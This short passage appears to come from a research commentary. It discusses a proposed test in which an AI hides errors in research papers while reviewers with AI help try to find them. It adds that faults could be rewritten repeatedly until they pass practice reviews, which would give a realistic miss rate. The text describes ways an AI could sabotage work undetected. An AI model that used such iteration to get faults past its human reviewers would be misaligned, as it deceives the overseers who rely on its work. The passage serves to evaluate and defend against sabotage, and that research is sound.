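The paper proposes a harder test, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A coordinator could similarly let an AI rewrite a planted fault repeatedly and keep the versions that pass practice reviews. This would produce a higher and probably more realistic miss rate than faults written once by a person would. The final test needs fresh reviewers, since the practice reviewers would have learned what to look for. Even then,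 a low miss rate would show only that this AI failed to find a way to get faults past the reviewers in the attempts it had.
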